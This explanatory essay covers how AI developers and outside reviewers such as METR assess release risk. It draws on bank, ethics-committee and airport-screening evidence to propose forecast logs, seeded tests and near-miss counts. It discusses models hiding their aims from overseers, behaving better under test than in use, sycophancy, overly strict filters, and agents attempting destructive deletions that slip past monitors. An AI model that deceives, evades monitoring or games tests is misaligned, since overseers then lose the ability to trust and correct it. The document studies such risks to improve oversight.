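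Readers can't judge for themselves who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its redactions to the pilot report a year earlier were small, and METR judged them reasonable.

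This explanation is plausible, since details of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. METR also had the right to say that text had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is more impartial and just as competent.

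Seeing the redacted evidence didn't remove the uncertainty. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. An outside reviewer who sees everything the company has still can't resolve the uncertainty if the company doesn't have the right evidence.

### An outside review with almost no access

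Google DeepMind's reviewers had the opposite problem. In 2025 the company published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that a model could do severe harm while hiding its aims only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

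*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders checked this argument. Each worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, except that the company clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The reviewers then worked together to check its scope and logic, make their own list of ways an AI model inside Google could cause severe harm, and look for counterexamples to DeepMind's assumptions. They also wrote arguments for the opposite conclusion and developed the three most promising.

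Some of the gaps were basic. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "Gemini" meant the model alone or the model with tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make decisions or had written it only as research.

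They then disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. CrowdStrike is a good example because the crash cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half of what the reviewers count as severe. Both were also accidents, and a saboteur would still have to get a harmful change past people who might be looking for one. Even so, the examples show that this may take much less than world-class stealth, which weakens DeepMind's argument.

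The reviewers advise others to begin by asking which decision a safety case is meant to support, what harm it covers, how people will use the system, and how long the case will stay valid. The last question is awkward for DeepMind because its engineers are trying to improve some of the abilities that would undermine its case, since those abilities also make a product more useful. The reviewers also recommend working out the dangers independently before comparing them with the developer's list, and checking every step of the argument for reasons it might fail. They acknowledge that one of their methods, a formal way of weighing evidence, gave results that weren't directly useful.

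None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. People with only a published document can find undefined words and missing steps, but they can't discover that a factual statement in it is wrong, as METR did when it asked Anthropic about training. Their one advantage over METR is that they don't depend on access the company could withdraw.

### Whether outsiders see anything different

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If an internal team misses 30% of serious problems and an outside team independently misses 30%, both will miss only 9%. If the outside team relies on the internal team's evidence, both could miss close to 30%.

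Outside reviewers can depend heavily on the company they are reviewing. For its September 2026 review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. It also drew on its knowledge of earlier models and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. If nobody at Anthropic had noticed a problem, METR's best chance of finding it would have been its own tests.

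Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Some of METR's staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges argues is worth a lot of money. Above all, Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time.

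Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR can hardly be operationally independent while it needs Anthropic's permission to see anything. But Gyges goes too far in dismissing METR as no check at all. A reviewer who only wanted to keep Anthropic happy wouldn't have called the company's report "far from adequate", or suggested that Anthropic had missed its own warning threshold.

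METR agreed with Anthropic five times out of five, but that doesn't show whether METR is too lenient, because an honest reviewer would also have agreed each time if the risk really was low. A case where METR thinks the risk is high and Anthropic doesn't will be a harder test. METR has no power to delay or stop a release. It can only publish its criticism, and in some of these reviews it needed Anthropic's consent to do so.

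These reviews also look almost entirely for signs of too little caution. Most of the 12 issues in METR's 2025 review were reasons to be less reassured, and METR's remit did not include assessing whether the drawbacks of any of Anthropic's precautions outweighed their benefits. Agreement that a risk is "low" also doesn't mean that a release was right. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as withholding a safe model, the company should refuse to release a model when the chance of catastrophe is above about one in 10,000. A one-in-1,000 chance sounds low, but it is ten times that threshold.

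## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Unlike METR, the risk managers in the mortgage study could reject loans, and their bank soon learned how the approved loans turned out. The table compares the seven cases on these and other points.

| Case | When outcomes are known | How often harm occurs | Who gets the blame | Do reviewers know things the project team doesn't? | Can they say no? | What the evidence shows |
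|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Within two years | About 3% of loans default | Missed hazard: risk managers. Needless refusal: nobody, but the bank expects them to accept a certain share | No | Yes | One bank: review more than halved defaults |
| Bank-wide risk departments | Months or years | Rarely, but losses can be huge | Missed hazard: executives and risk staff. Needless refusal: risk staff, for losing a client | Little, and they rely on the business for details | On paper | Banks with strong departments had smaller losses, but the cause is unclear. One bank's staff saw a danger and gave way |
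| Money-laundering compliance | Years later, if ever | Unknown | Missed hazard: the bank, through fines. Needless report or closure: nobody | Some, from software alerts and account histories | Yes, the bank can close accounts | Many reports lead nowhere, some banks miss serious crime, and nobody counts wrongful closures |
| Research ethics committees | During the trial for injuries, never for refused trials | About 0.6 serious unexpected harms per 100 studies at one US agency | Missed hazard: committee and researchers. Needless refusal: complaints but no penalty | Rarely | Yes | Committees disagree about the same trial, and nobody has measured how much harm they prevent |
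| OpenAI's April 2025 update | Days for the flattery, months for harm to mental health | Unknown | Missed hazard: OpenAI. Needless delay: probably the testers | Yes, from long conversations with the model | Apparently not | One launch: good scores outweighed a correct warning |
| AI models held back or filtered | Days for wrong answers, perhaps never for weapons | Unknown | Either error: the developer | Unclear from outside | The developer can, but its reviewers' own power is unclear | Filters block most known attacks and some legitimate work. Nobody knows if they have prevented an attack |
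| Outside reviews of AI risk reports | Perhaps never | No catastrophe so far | Missed hazard: developer and perhaps reviewer. Harsh verdict: the reviewer could lose access | Usually they know less | No | Reviewers found errors and weak arguments, but METR agreed with Anthropic's rating all five times |

### What goes with better decisions

Only the mortgage study shows that review improved outcomes. It is also the only case in which harm was common enough and came quickly enough for anyone to measure an improvement. So we can't tell from the table whether review works best under those conditions or is just easiest to test there. Ethics committees could be preventing a lot of harm that the studies so far have missed.

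Reviewers don't seem to need extra knowledge. In slides on the mortgage study, Berg described the bank's arrangement as "same information, different incentives". OpenAI's testers knew something that the test scores didn't show, but it made no difference because they apparently couldn't stop the launch. Credit Suisse's risk staff knew about the danger from Archegos and had some power to act, but rarely used it. These cases suggest that reviewers need both the power to refuse and a reason to use it. However, OpenAI's launch is the only case here in which a harmful project went ahead after reviewers without a veto objected, and Credit Suisse is the only well-documented case in which reviewers had a veto but gave way.

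Reviewers also seem to do better when they can check the facts themselves, as a mortgage reviewer can with a payslip. The Swiss credit officers that Brown and colleagues studied often had only a loan officer's opinion to rely on.

Creating a risk committee or appointing a chief risk officer may achieve little by itself. The Dodd–Frank Act required listed US bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared banks that had to create these roles with banks that already had them, and banks just above the size thresholds with banks just below. Risk fell after the law passed, but neither comparison showed that the new committees had reduced it. One comparison gave weak evidence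 that appointing a chief risk officer increased risk, and the other showed no effect. The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), also reports no evidence of an effect.

With only 94 banks, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Banks that appointed a risk officer only because the law required it may also have given that person little authority. That would fit Ellul and Yerramilli's results, since their index included pay and seniority. But the new result would also make sense if a strong risk department is mainly a sign of a cautious bank.

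Review seems most likely to add only friction where reviewers can ask for anything without consequences for themselves. Ethics committees can demand changes to a leaflet that similar committees wouldn't mention, and compliance staff can file a weak report without anyone objecting. The mortgage bank's risk managers couldn't so easily refuse applications just to be safe, because they were expected to accept a certain share. A fixed share can also do harm, because a bank should refuse more applications when it receives an unusually bad batch.

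### The arithmetic of adding reviewers

Organisations often respond to a missed hazard by requiring another approval. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) analyses how this affects two kinds of error, rejecting sound projects and approving harmful ones. Suppose a reviewer passes 90% of sound projects and stops 80% of harmful ones. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve, they pass 81% of sound projects (90% × 90%) and stop 96% of harmful ones, because only 4% (20% × 20%) get past both.

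We can check whether that is an improvement by considering 1,000 projects, 50 of them harmful, with a loss of 19 for each missed hazard and 1 for each needless refusal, as in the earlier examples.

| Rule | Sound projects passed | Harmful projects stopped | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 80% | 285 |
| Either of two can approve | 99% | 64% | 352 |
| Both of two must approve | 81% | 96% | 219 |
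| All three must approve | 73% | 99% | 265 |
| Any two of three must approve | 97% | 90% | 125 |

A second veto is worthwhile here, but a third does more harm than good because it blocks fewer than two additional harmful projects and about 77 additional sound ones.

Sah and Stiglitz suggest deciding whether to require a second approval by asking what you would do if two reviewers disagreed. If you would go ahead, the second approval isn't worth requiring. In this example, the reviewers disagree about 18% of sound projects and 32% of harmful ones, so a project they disagree about has an 8.6% chance of being harmful. That is above the 5% threshold, so the organisation should refuse it. If fewer than about 2.9% of projects were harmful, that chance would be below 5%, and the loss from sound projects blocked by the second veto would outweigh the harm it prevented.

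The two-out-of-three rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, because one reviewer's mistake can't decide the outcome. It also takes more of the reviewers' time, which the totals leave out. Three reviewers working at once must each read all 1,000 projects, but they decide sooner than two working in sequence, where the second reads only the 865 that the first approved. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, point out that a chain of approvals causes the longest delays, which can be expensive if a competitor is working on the same idea.

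All of this depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the pair still passes 90% of sound projects and stops 80% of harmful ones, so the second review adds delay without stopping any more harmful projects. If the second reviewer copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half, the pair stops 88% of harmful projects instead of 96%.

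Reviewers can copy each other without meaning to. Sah (1991) warns in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that people who share information can contaminate each other's judgement. Reviewers who never speak to each other can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. The test scores for OpenAI's April 2025 update didn't reveal its sycophancy, so ten more people reading them wouldn't have found it.

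The arithmetic also assumes that a new reviewer doesn't change how anyone else behaves. But project teams may prepare more carefully, as the mortgage bank's loan officers perhaps did, or exaggerate more, as the Swiss loan officers did.

### Who complains about which mistake

Reviewers face two opposite pressures. Blame for visible harm pushes them to refuse, most clearly in money-laundering compliance, where the penalties are one-sided. They are also pushed to approve when they depend on the people they review or fear their complaints. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, shows how fear of complaints can bias even a regulator who takes no bribes and wants to do a good job.

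In Leaver's model, a regulator decides whether to be tough or generous with a company, for example by cutting the prices it can charge or leaving them alone. The right choice is to be tough if the company's costs are low and generous if they are high. The company knows its costs, but the regulator has only imperfect evidence of them. Some regulators are better at judging that evidence than others, and all of them want future employers or colleagues to think well of them. The company threatens to complain publicly, or "squawk", if the regulator is wrongly tough, but keeps quiet if the regulator is wrongly generous.

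Suppose half of regulators are able and judge correctly 90% of the time, while the rest are weak and judge correctly 60% of the time. High and low costs are equally likely. If everyone follows the evidence, an employer who sees a tough decision turn out right will put the chance that the regulator is able at 60%, or at 20% if the decision turns out wrong. Nobody learns whether a generous decision was right, so the employer's estimate stays at 50%.

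A weak regulator who is tough can therefore expect an average rating of 60% × 60% + 40% × 20% = 44%, which is worse than the 50% from being generous. An able regulator who is tough can expect 56%, which is better than being generous. Weak regulators who care enough about their reputation will sometimes be generous when the evidence favours toughness. They won't always be generous, because then any tough decision would prove that a regulator was able, and weak ones would want to be tough too.

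The bias reverses if people complain only about generous mistakes. It disappears if both kinds of mistake come to light, or neither does. So the model predicts that weaker reviewers will avoid whichever decision is more likely to expose their mistakes, not that reviewers are generally too lenient or too strict. This fits compliance staff, who file reports that nobody will criticise, and Credit Suisse's risk staff, who faced immediate objections from the business when they asked for a larger deposit.

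Leaver tested the idea on the US state commissions that regulate electricity prices, using data from 1982 to 1990. Commissioners with longer terms should worry less about their next job, so they should be more willing to open a price review when a company's costs are falling. A rival theory, that companies buy regulators' favour, predicts the opposite, because a long term gives a corrupt relationship more time to develop.

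The results fit the fear of complaints better. For companies whose costs had fallen the most, a six-year term instead of a five-year one was associated with a 12-percentage-point higher chance of a review. For companies whose costs had risen the most, term length made no difference. Household electricity prices were also about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower where terms were longer. Leaver puts the saving at about $20 a year per household, but a figure nearer $7 is more plausible because Leaver's estimate assumes that a home uses about 30,800 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times the usual amount.

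Commissioners with longer terms may also open more reviews because they have more experience. Leaver addresses this objection with a rough adjustment for experience, which strengthens the link with falling costs. Following individual commissioners as their terms run out would provide better evidence. The study also covers public officials who regulate outside companies, and an employee who reviews a colleague's project may have more to fear than a critical press release.

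### Which reviewers an AI developer's most resemble

The staff who advise an AI developer on whether to release a model are most like Credit Suisse's risk staff. They work for a company that earns money if the project goes ahead, and they depend on the project's builders for information. A colleague will complain about a delay long before anyone can show that it prevented harm. The staff who set the filters on a released model are more like compliance staff. They make a huge number of small decisions about strangers, and a biologist whose question is blocked has little influence over them.

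If this is right, the same developer could be too cautious about some harms and not cautious enough about others. Its reviewers would be strictest about harms that journalists could trace to one decision, such as a weapon built with a chatbot's help, and most lenient about slow harms with many causes. Anthropic's admission that its filters were stricter than ideal fits this, as does the mild sycophancy that OpenAI left in ChatGPT for months. But these are only two examples, and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that commercial pressure doesn't always determine the decision.

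AI reviewers can test a model themselves, whereas Credit Suisse's analysts had to ask the business for details of Archegos's positions. This advantage shrinks if a model behaves better in tests than in use. Reviewers would then be in a similar position to the Swiss credit officers, with overly favorable results and no independent record to check them against.

The comparison with mortgages is much weaker, mainly because catastrophes are so rare. If review halves the rate of harm from 5% to 2.5%, as with risky mortgages, a trial needs about 900 projects with review and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If review halves it from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, the trial needs about 47,000 in each group. No AI developer will ever release that many major models. A developer also can't plan to learn from catastrophes the way a bank can learn from bad mortgages, because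 the bank usually gets most of its money back, as Berg's bank expected to.

An AI developer can copy the mortgage bank by giving its reviewers the power to say no and not tying their pay to launches, but it can't assume that this will halve its risk.

A second reviewer can be worthwhile even when catastrophes are rare. Suppose one release in 1,000 would be catastrophic, and a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. With the error rates used above, a second veto would prevent an expected loss equivalent to 1.6 needless refusals per release, while adding about 0.09 needless refusals. This assumes that the second reviewer stops 80% of the hazards that the first one missed. If it stopped only 5%, the benefit would fall to 0.1, barely more than the harm from the extra refusals. No developer has seen enough catastrophes to know which figure is closer.

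## How an AI developer could measure missed hazards

A developer that has never caused a catastrophe can still find out how often its reviewers miss hazards. It can score their forecasts of minor incidents, plant flaws in the files they read, have two teams review the same case, and work out after each incident what the reviewers got wrong. Most of this has to begin before a release, because people can't reliably remember afterwards how worried they were.

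### Defining hazards and logging forecasts

The developer first has to decide what counts as a hazard for each kind of decision. For a new model, one definition might be "within 90 days of release, the model deletes a customer's files without permission in at least one confirmed case". For a model that only staff will use, it might be "the model gets into a system outside its test environment". Each definition needs a time limit and someone to rule on doubtful cases.

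*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats this as part of planning, the stage that determines how a company measures success or failure. The survey doesn't cover how to do the measuring, because it leaves out monitoring, review and record-keeping to keep its scope manageable.

Vague definitions can ruin the data. *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), by the US Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, describes how airports had to sort security incidents into 28 types. If a passenger set off an alarm and the screener didn't resolve it, staff could call this a checkpoint breach or improper screening. Managers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees screening at US airports, said that airports reported incidents very differently as a result.

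For every review, the log should list the evidence the reviewers saw, each reviewer's probability for each hazard, the verdict, any conditions, and the name of anyone who overruled them. Reviewers should write down their probabilities before they discuss the case. Otherwise, someone who has already decided to approve a project may feel more comfortable writing 2% than 8%. If the project goes ahead with changes, reviewers should estimate the probabilities again for the changed version. Otherwise, a reviewer who spots a 30% risk and gets it fixed will appear to have been too cautious.

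The developer can then calculate a Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, with an incident counted as 1 and no incident as 0, so a perfect score is 0.

| Possible incident within 90 days | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a failed task as finished | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
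| Outsiders get past a filter | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model uses a tool it was told to avoid | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Model deletes a customer's files | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Model shows one customer another's data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

This reviewer scores 0.13. Someone who put every incident at 40%, the share that happened, would be perfectly calibrated but score 0.24. Most of the reviewer's error comes from the forecast about the filter, so that is the one to ask about. But five forecasts are far too few to judge anyone.

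Severe incidents are too rare to show reliably which reviewers are accurate, so most of the data has to come from minor ones. Suppose the true chance of a severe incident is 1% per release, and one reviewer says 1% while another says 0.1%. There is a 67% chance that no severe incident will happen in 40 releases, and the reviewer who said 0.1% will then have the better score. But if reviewers give 100 possible minor incidents a 20% chance each and 40 happen, they are clearly underestimating the risk.

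A reviewer who is good at predicting file deletions may be bad at judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so the developer should score reviewers separately on each kind of hazard.

### Planting flaws in the files

A seeded test is a case with a known flaw that a tester places in the review queue. The tester might remove a required evaluation from a file, or write a summary saying the model passed a test when the results show it failed. The tester keeps the true file and reveals the flaw as soon as the reviewers give their verdict, before anyone acts on it.

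If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted flaws, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. If they find 56 of 80, the interval narrows to 59% to 79%. A developer running 20 tests a year can therefore identify a very poor review process but can't detect a small improvement in a decent one.

Airports have tested their staff this way for many years. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious and immediately learn whether it was planted. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examines 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

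The researchers compared screeners' scores on planted images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of catching the real items. However, screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted ones. A developer should therefore use seeded tests to compare one year with another, not to estimate how many real hazards its reviewers catch.

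Screeners each had to view about 100 planted images before 70% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between them. Researchers recommend at least 80% for decisions that affect someone's job, and reaching that took an average of 214 images per screener. An AI developer can't plant that many flaws for each reviewer of major releases, so it should test the review process as a whole instead of ranking individuals.

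Scores at the airport rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they got to know the images. By the end, the airport needed twice as many images to tell good screeners from weaker ones. An AI developer using a similar test would have to keep replacing flaws that every reviewer finds.

Planted items that look fake are a smaller problem than planted items that are easy to find. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 images from an airport's system to 83 screeners. About one image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. This raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point, whereas leaving out bags with little in them lowered it by about 10 points. An AI developer should therefore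 hide some flaws in long submissions full of ambiguous results, not only in short, tidy ones.

Seeded tests may also improve review, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. A reviewer who hasn't found a serious flaw in two years may stop looking carefully. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the software tells them it contains no planted test item. Reviewers could make a similar mistake. If a reviewer asks about a missing evaluation and learns that the omission isn't a test, they still have to find out why the evaluation is missing.

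### How staff defeat the tests

The DHS Office of Inspector General confirmed that staff at San Francisco's airport cheated on covert security tests between August 2003 and May 2004. They followed testers on foot and on surveillance cameras, then warned screeners that a tester was coming. The office (2009) later investigated an email titled "Notice of Possible Security Test" from a senior TSA official.

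Staff can also recognise a test without anyone deliberately tipping them off. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), the TSA hired a contractor to repeat local staff's covert tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse when the contractor ran them. Local managers had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that checkpoint screeners still had lower detection rates when testers came from TSA headquarters than when local testers ran the same scenarios. One screener said that colleagues often knew a test was under way because officials always used the same bag. At another airport, the official in charge of the tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them.

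An AI developer would face the same problem, because the people who prepare a false file may socialize with the people who review it. Internal audit or an outsider should choose the flaws, tell as few people as possible, and never reuse a flaw that reviewers have seen. The developer can also copy the TSA's check by having outsiders repeat some of the internal tests. If reviewers do much worse on the outsiders' versions, they are probably learning about the internal tests in advance, or the internal tests are too easy.

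A high score is also weak evidence that reviewers would catch hazards nobody thought to plant. Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, a tester at OpenAI could have repeatedly removed evaluations from the file without revealing that the company had no evaluation for sycophancy.

### Reviewing the same case twice

For a sample of cases, the developer can give the same file to two teams that don't know about each other. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, did this with 10% of the papers submitted in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35% of papers. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite verdicts,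 so a team's unanimity doesn't guarantee that another team would reach the same verdict.

Reviewers were also supposed to flag papers that raised ethical concerns, which is closer to what AI safety reviewers do. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. If they had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers.

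The overlap between two teams' lists of problems gives a rough estimate of how many problems both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose team A finds 12 problems, team B finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. B found 8 of A's 12, so it seems to catch about two-thirds of problems. If its 10 problems are two-thirds of the total, the total is 15. The teams found 14 between them, so they both missed one. If only 3 problems were on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 40, including 21 that both teams missed.

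The method assumes that the problems are real and that the teams make their mistakes independently. If some problems are hard for everyone to spot, the true number of missed problems is higher than the estimate.

When reviewers disagree, the developer needs to know whether one is always stricter or whether they differ unpredictably from case to case. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), a paper on cancer treatment that draws on a book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, calls the first level noise and the second pattern noise. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, which comes from temporary causes such as tiredness.

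| Case | Reviewer A's forecast | Reviewer B's forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| 2 | 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| 3 | 10% | 13% | 3 points |
| 4 | 4% | 10% | 6 points |

B's forecasts are 5 points higher on average, which is level noise. Subtracting 5 from each difference leaves −1, 2, −2 and 1, which is pattern noise. The square of the total noise equals the sum of the squares of the two kinds, and on that measure level noise accounts for 91% of the disagreement. To find out whether A or B is right, the company would need the log, once it contains enough outcomes. If most of the disagreement were pattern noise, clearer criteria might help, or the company could average several independent forecasts. To measure occasion noise, it could give reviewers a disguised version of a case they judged months earlier.

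With more reviewers, a statistician can estimate how much of the variation in forecasts comes from the cases and how much from the people judging them. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, did this with 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers by 12,649 experts. Differences in the experts' severity explained 26% of the variation in ratings, while differences between papers explained 18%. A more detailed model also allowed for experts weighing qualities such as novelty differently. In that model, differences between experts explained 61% of the variation, mostly because of those weights, and papers and journals together explained 7%. A developer that compared only its reviewers' average forecasts could therefore overlook most of their disagreement.

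Safety reviewers may not differ this much. The experts chose which papers to rate, and the lowest rating was "good", so the papers may have varied little in quality. At least three-quarters of the papers also had only one rating, so it is hard to tell whether an unusual rating was due to the expert or the paper. However, Ward and colleagues got similar results when they used only papers with at least two ratings.

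### Going back over incidents

To work out what to fix after an incident, investigators should find the review in the log and ask whether the reviewers saw the problem, whether they could have seen it, and whether someone overruled them.

| What the log shows | What to change |
|---|---|
| Reviewers objected and someone overruled them | Who can stop a release, and on what grounds |
| Reviewers saw the risk and accepted it | Perhaps nothing, if their forecasts are calibrated and the threshold is right |
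| The evidence was in the file but they missed it | Reviewers' time, training or expertise |
| An affordable test would have revealed it | The list of required tests |
| No affordable test would have revealed it | Monitoring after release |
| Nobody reviewed the project | Which projects need review |

The second row is easy to misjudge. If reviewers correctly estimate that each of 100 releases has a 3% chance of going wrong and approve them all, about three will go wrong. An investigator who looks only at those three will see that reviewers knew about the danger and approved the releases.

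To reduce hindsight bias, the developer could mix the file from the release that led to an incident with files from several similar releases that went well, then give them all to people who don't know which is which. If they can't pick out the incident file, the original reviewers probably couldn't have either. The comparison also helps avoid false explanations. If six of ten incident files lack a certain evaluation, but so do six of ten files from releases that went well, its absence probably didn't cause the incidents.

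Finding the cause of a missed hazard helps only if someone acts on it. The TSA had its testers record the cause of every test that screeners failed, and in 2015 it created a process for fixing wider weaknesses. By September 2018, the TSA had formally resolved none of the nine weaknesses its inspectors had submitted to this process, according to GAO. Officials sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. An AI developer should give each finding an owner and a deadline on the day the investigation ends.

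### What a clean record can show

None of these methods directly measures the risk of a rare disaster. If a developer has made 40 releases without a severe incident, the true rate of severe incidents could still be about 7% per release. At that rate, the chance of 40 clean releases in a row is about 5% (0.93^40), so the record doesn't rule out a 7% rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for this calculation. If something hasn't happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% interval for its probability is about 3/n. To show that the risk is below one in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 releases without an incident. This assumes that every release carries the same risk, but each new model may be able to do more damage than the last.

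Treating the upper limit as a best estimate leads to bad decisions. A developer with a 5% threshold that used 7% as its estimate would have to refuse its next release only because it had made too few releases before. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such attempts to be conservative can backfire. They recommend combining the clean record with everything else people know.

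Suppose that before the first release, capability tests and expert judgement pointed to a one in 1,000 risk of disaster per release, and that the developer gives that estimate as much weight as a record of one disaster in 1,000 earlier releases. After 40 releases without a disaster, its estimate should fall from 0.1% to 0.096%. The clean record barely changes the estimate, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on the original judgement. A developer that assumes no prior knowledge must still choose how to represent that assumption, and two standard methods give estimates of 2.4% and 1.2% for the same 40 releases.

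### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because of a safeguard or luck. An AI agent might try to delete a customer's database, for example, and fail only because it lacks permission. Near misses happen far more often than disasters, so they can help a developer estimate the risk of a kind of disaster it has never had.

Suppose an agent attempts something destructive in one task out of 1,000, a monitor misses one attempt in 50, and the permission system fails to stop one attempt in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one disaster in 5 million tasks. The developer can measure all three without having a disaster.

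The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. The attempts that the monitor misses may also be the cleverest, and so the most likely to get around the permission system. If a fifth of them succeed, instead of one in 100, the true rate is one disaster in 250,000 tasks, which is 20 times as high. The developer would have to measure how often the permission system stops these attempts, and there may be very few to study.

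Near misses are also evidence only about disasters that would happen in a similar way. A thousand blocked attempts to delete files contain almost no information about whether a model could help someone make a virus.

Counts of incidents and near misses are hard to interpret because they depend on what people report. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index, in which documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The paper calls these totals severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires them to report only the more serious cases. AI use also grew, so the rise doesn't show that the risk per user increased. Inside a company, a team that reports 30 near misses may be more dangerous than one that reports three, or it may just be more honest. If managers reward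 low counts, teams will report fewer of their near misses.

A developer can avoid some of this by having software count blocked attempts and dividing the total by the number of tasks. But software counts only the attempts it detects, so if a new model were better at hiding what it was doing, the number of recorded near misses would fall.

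## How an AI developer could measure needless refusals and delays

Refused projects have no outcomes, so nobody can find needless refusals by counting incidents. Courts and lenders have the same problem. For example, a judge never learns whether a defendant jailed before trial would have committed a crime if released. Economists have found several ways to estimate these unseen outcomes. An AI developer can use the same methods, but only where the possible harm is small and reversible.

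### Predicting what refused projects would have done

The easiest way is to extrapolate from approved cases. A lender can model how its borrowers' incomes and debts relate to whether they repaid, then use the model to predict whether the people it refused would have repaid. The prediction will be wrong if the lender refused people for reasons that aren't in the data. If a loan officer turned someone down because a payslip looked forged, a model given only the stated income will predict repayment, and a sound refusal will look needless.

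Software companies make similar predictions about changes to their code. Some ban nearly all changes during important events, when an outage would do the most damage. At Amazon's Prime Video, these freezes block every change, although only about 5% of changes have caused incidents, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). The paper tests a model that predicts from the code alone which changes are risky. The model caught 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky.

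If those rates hold when 50 of 1,000 changes are harmful, the model flags about 39 harmful changes and 3 safe ones. The company could then release about 947 safe changes that a freeze would have blocked, along with 11 harmful ones. The paper describes this as reducing the freeze "without compromising safety", which is an overstatement because about a fifth of the harmful changes get through. Releasing the unflagged changes is still better than freezing them all unless an incident is more than about 90 times as bad as delaying a safe change.

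Meta built a similar risk score to let low-risk code changes through during freezes, and now also uses it to decide which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) gives an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Each part of the company can set its own threshold.

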